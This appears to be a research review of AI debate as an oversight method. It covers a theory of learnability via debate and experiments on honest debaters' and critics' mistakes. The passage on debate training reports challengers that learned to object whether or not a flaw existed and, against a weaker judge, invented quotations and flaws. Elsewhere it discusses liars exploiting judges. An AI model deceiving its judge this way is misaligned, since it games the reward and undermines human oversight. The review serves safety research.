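Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study what debaters learn from a long series of debates. They object that earlier theory assumed that debaters already know how the judge decides, and ignored that debate is a method of training. In their setting, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges. In each round, the defender answers a new yes-or-no question, the two debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never learn whether the answer was true.

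Their main setting assumes a sound judge, meaning that for every question, only the true answer has a winning strategy in the sense of the 2018 theorem. They call a round irrefutable if the defender gives the true answer with arguments that no reply can defeat.

A player's regret is the amount by which its losses exceed the fewest it could have had. A defender who knew the judge would never have to lose, so its regret is simply the number of debates it loses, $L_P$. A challenger can't avoid losing irrefutable rounds. If it loses $L_R$ rounds and $U$ rounds were irrefutable, its regret is $L_R-U$. The total number $M$ of wrong answers then satisfies

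$$M\le L_P+(L_R-U).$$

The proof has two steps. The answer is always true in an irrefutable round, so at most $T-U$ of the $T$ answers can be wrong. Exactly one side loses each round, so $T=L_P+L_R$.

Suppose the defender loses 30 of 1,000 debates and 950 of the rounds were irrefutable. The defender's regret is 30, the challenger's is $970-950=20$, and at most 50 answers were wrong. Nobody could calculate this bound from the scores alone, because they show only the 30 losses, and working out which rounds were irrefutable would require knowing the judge's rule completely.

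Unlike the bound for approximate equilibria, this one doesn't divide by a reward gap. But the two regrets add up to $T-U$, the number of rounds in which the defender fell short of a perfect case, so a better challenger lowers its own regret only by raising the defender's by the same amount. A perfect case is also harder to make in a deeper debate. A defender that states 20 sub-claims per debate and gets 1% of its sub-claims wrong would fall short in 18% of debates, and the bound would allow 18% of answers to be wrong even if every opening answer was true.

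The bound is more useful as a training target, since wrong answers become rare if both debaters learn to keep their regret low. Lechner and colleagues show that minimizing losses is not an adequate substitute for keeping regret low. In their example, the debaters face the same question repeatedly, and the defender can choose between two arguments. The judge always gives the true answer if the defender uses one argument, but adopts whatever the challenger says if the defender uses the other. The defender starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after a loss.

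In the worst case, any challenger could lose every round, so one that always agrees with the defender counts as optimal here. Against this challenger, with probability 1/4, the defender starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument, then wins every debate and is wrong every time. If the challenger contradicts the defender instead, the defender makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the series lasts. A very high win rate may therefore mean that the defender is honest, or that the challenger is not testing its answers.

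Minimizing regret doesn't guarantee success either. In another example, debaters that minimize their worst-case regret still get half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative training deserves more study. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the defender keeps guessing on a question whose answer the judge reveals every time. This counts as optimal only because harder questions, which never come up, could have forced just as many losses. A defender that learned from the verdicts would have an equally good worst case and make far fewer mistakes. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of answering correctly, which debate training is supposed to bring about.

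The remaining theorems concern wrong verdicts from the judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, a small share of false feedback raises the long-run error rate by about the same amount. False feedback can do more damage in debate. If cooperating debaters could limit themselves to $m$ mistakes with a perfect judge, then $k$ wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to $km$. A method based on majority votes keeps the expected number below $16km$.

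One of their examples shows how random errors can make learning impossible. All questions have the same unknown answer, and for each question three of the four possible exchanges of arguments lead the judge to it. Debaters who argue at random and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, over any number of rounds. If a randomly chosen third of the verdicts are always wrong, the judge gives the true answer exactly half the time, and nothing can be learned. With 20% wrong verdicts, the judge still gives the true answer 60% of the time, and a majority vote will eventually find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* expects random human errors to average out, but in this example they do so only if fewer than a third of the verdicts are wrong.

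An honest debater's mistake does less harm than a wrong verdict in this setting. When an honest debater argues badly and loses, the verdict is still correct given the arguments the judge heard, so a learner that stores the whole exchange can still learn correctly from it. But a training method that records only who won can't distinguish the mistake from a lie.

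## What experiments show of honest debaters' mistakes

Most experiments on debate record who won or whether the judge was right, but not what the honest side got wrong. A few give some evidence about these mistakes, mostly from short debates where the debaters don't split claims into sub-claims.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger gives probabilities for the sub-claims instead of disputing one. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about texts that often run to several thousand words. Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, played the defender and the challenger. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger models stood in for the human judge, checking the last claim several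 times and taking the majority verdict.

Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Every round updated the challenger to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Every fifth round also updated the defender by reinforcement learning.

Neither model learned much. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The defender's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, with defender rewards close to zero.

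In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first sub-claim didn't represent the claim above it, and the next had no direct connection to the first. These are faulty decompositions, one of the basic kinds of mistake. The challenger gave every sub-claim a probability close to 50%, although it could read the text. Under the theory's payoffs, a defender that could tell whether the last claim was true would gain half a point against such a challenger. The low rewards suggest that the defenders either couldn't tell or hadn't learned to use this ability.

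Guan and Hou diagnose a mismatch between the theory's incentives and gradient training. The theory shows that honesty earns more reward at equilibrium, but training moves a model towards the equilibrium only if the rewards along the way favour that direction. In their runs, incoherent sub-claims made the judge's answers noisy. The noise made it harder for the challenger to learn accurate probabilities, which weakened the defender's reward signal. They consider the failure structural, not merely a result of small scale.

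The experiment is too small to settle that. The defender was updated only every fifth round, or about 20 times in 100 rounds, so it isn't surprising that it barely changed. The debate trees were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. The challenger's training also rewarded accuracy, whereas in the theory the challenger tries to minimize the defender's payoff. Guan and Hou didn't count honest mistakes or assign either model the role of an honest debater. But their results suggest that small models may fail to produce a usable split at all, which is a more basic problem than an occasional wrong answer.

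### Critics that can agree or disagree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to counting honest challengers' errors. One copy of a model solved a problem, a second copy acted as critic and said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged. The critic had no assigned side, so its errors were presumably honest. The problems were programming tasks with automatic tests and abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection.

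Elasky and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all debates. The table converts these shares into separate error rates for wrong and right solutions.

| Critic and task | Wrong solutions it accepted | Right solutions it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programming | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programming | 53% | 4% |
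| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 37% | 16% |

The critics missed real flaws far more often than they objected to correct solutions. If a challenger missed 22% of false claims at every level, it would get through ten levels without a miss only 8% of the time. But the critics were judging complete solutions to hard problems, and the sub-claims in a recursive debate should be easier to judge.

Many of these errors were probably not slips that a second attempt would usually avoid. On the puzzles, critics that accepted a wrong solution had mostly adopted the solver's misreading. In an earlier study, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument when both debaters were wrong, and that reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

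Two errors that Elasky and colleagues describe look like slips. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct row of numbers, then misread a 6 in the solver's identical row as a 7 and called the solution wrong. In a programming task, the critic traced correct code by hand but did not reduce a counter at the end of each loop. In each case, the solver pointed out the mistake and the critic repeated it. The rules did not let a critic change sides during a debate, so neither critic could have withdrawn its verdict.

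#### Whether the critics' errors decided the verdict

In the three pairings where debate helped the judge, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was within 3 percentage points of the critic's, which suggests that the critic's errors often became the judge's. With Gemini, the critic and the judge each accepted 10 wrong solutions in 120 debates, but the totals don't show whether they were the same 10.

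The totals do give a lower limit on how many of the critics' errors were harmless. The gpt-oss critic accepted about 170 wrong solutions and its judge accepted about 133, so the judge must have rejected at least about 37 that the critic had approved. The smaller Qwen critic objected to about 106 correct solutions and its judge rejected about 74, so the judge must have accepted at least about 32 despite the critic's objections.

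An honest critic can make a mistake and lose for a different reason. In one debate, a gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0, but it also said the program would print 0, when it would print 4. The judge upheld the program only because it relied on a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code. It never considered the critic's counterexample, so the critic's mistake about the output didn't affect the verdict.

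Later speeches rarely corrected earlier mistakes. In the pairings where debate helped, the verdict after the full debate matched the verdict after the critic's opening alone in 94–99% of cases.

### Critics trained to win

Training can turn an honest critic into one that objects whether or not there is a flaw. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems. The model played both a defender, which wrote a solution, and a challenger, which criticized it. A weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. This training worked, unlike Guan and Hou's. The defender's accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without a challenger, and didn't decline with further training. However, the debate was much simpler, with one criticism and no sub-claims.

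In one version, the challenger was told to confirm correct solutions and to criticize only flaws that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely later, because it earned reward only when the judge ruled against the defender. By the end, it behaved just like a challenger told to make the strongest case against every solution, so an observer could no longer assume that its mistaken objections were honest errors.

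When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the challenger invented quotations and flaws. Almost all of its valid objections were about the defender's copying errors. This is some evidence that a trained opponent learns to look for real mistakes, but the observation comes from reading transcripts, without a count.

An honest challenger can also lose even when it has the right answer. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained challengers using the correct answers. One learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

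### Debates between people

The best-known figures on honest mistakes are older and come from a small sample. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports on 154 debates between people about science fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Many of the debaters were on New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates.

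The researchers then labelled the possible causes of each wrong verdict. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 21%, it didn't respond to its opponent, and in 8% it said something false and the opponent exposed it. All the percentages fit a total of 24 wrongly judged debates, which would mean 11, 5 and 2 cases. With so few cases, the percentages are very uncertain. If we treat the debates as a random sample, a standard 95% interval is about 26% to 67% for failing to present evidence and 1% to 27% for exposed falsehoods.

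These figures don't show that the mistakes decided the debates. Each wrong verdict received about 2.4 labels on average, so the labels overlap. Judges missed a clear argument by the honest side in 38% of these debates and ended 25% of them after a single round. The researchers also labelled only the debates that the honest side lost, so they couldn't compare how common the mistakes were in wins and losses. If honest debaters had also used evidence poorly in 60 of the 130 debates they won, that fault would have been equally common in both.

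Exposed falsehoods may have been rare partly because the rules were lenient. Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish every revealed lie as severely as possible, since an honest debater might have made a mistake. Judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. The honest debater had misread part of the story in one wrongly judged debate and had lied on purpose in another, thinking this would help it win. The two exposed falsehoods may therefore not both have been mistakes.

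Michael and colleagues expect the honest side's mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve, but they note that dishonest debaters would improve too. In their experiments, GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, yet judges were right in 78% of its debates, not significantly different from 84% for people. One reason may be that GPT-4 was also a poor liar. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, they saw through GPT-4's dishonest advice 87% of the time and people's only 60%.

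Later work has mostly measured judges' verdicts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of human judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The results don't show how many of the remaining errors came from a weak or mistaken argument by the honest side.

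### A liar that can adapt

In the 2018 image game, two players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak judge. The results give some idea of how much a liar gains by waiting to see what the honest player does. With six randomly chosen pixels and no debate, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Debate raised this to 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it didn't, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so accuracy rose only to 74.4% and the honest player lost more than twice as often.

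The order of play also mattered much more when the liar could change its story. Against a liar committed to its story, the honest player won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Against an uncommitted liar, it won 81.5% when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first, which left the liar the last move.

These losses weren't necessarily due to mistakes. Irving and colleagues used search programs that had full access to the judge, so both sides played close to as well as possible. Many of the successful lies with commitment involved an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to an empty space where an 8 would have a line.

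One comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of imperfect play. For each image, the committed liar played nine games, one for each false digit, and Irving and colleagues counted its best result. The search programs made some random errors, so the liar had nine chances to benefit from a lucky game. When the researchers averaged three games for each false digit to reduce the luck, the honest player's win rate rose from 87.7% to 88.9%, and with four pixels from 83.8% to 85.2%. Random errors had therefore added more than one percentage point to the win rate of a liar that could pick its best result.

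By analogy, a liar in a recursive debate should gain from seeing the honest debater's answers before choosing which to dispute. The image game supports that general idea, but its debates had no sub-claims, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be.

### The missing measurements

None of these experiments measures how often honest debaters slip at each level of a deep recursive debate, or how often a single slip decides the outcome. Barnes and Christiano's debates between people split claims recursively, but *Debate update* gives neither figure.

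Researchers could measure both on problems where a program can check every sub-claim, such as counting primes. They would record every answer the honest debater gives and ask each question several times, to separate random slips from errors it makes every time. Measuring an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would take roughly 9,500 answers. If slips are independent, about 475 debates of depth 10 and width 2 would provide that many.

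To find out whether a mistake was decisive, researchers could return to the point where it happened and run the rest of the debate many times, both with the mistake and with the correct answer in its place. This is practical with language models, since Kenton and colleagues already sample several replies to the same opening when they train their debaters. The liar would need to be trained against the particular honest debater, because an opponent that hasn't learned that debater's weaknesses would make its mistakes look less harmful than they are.
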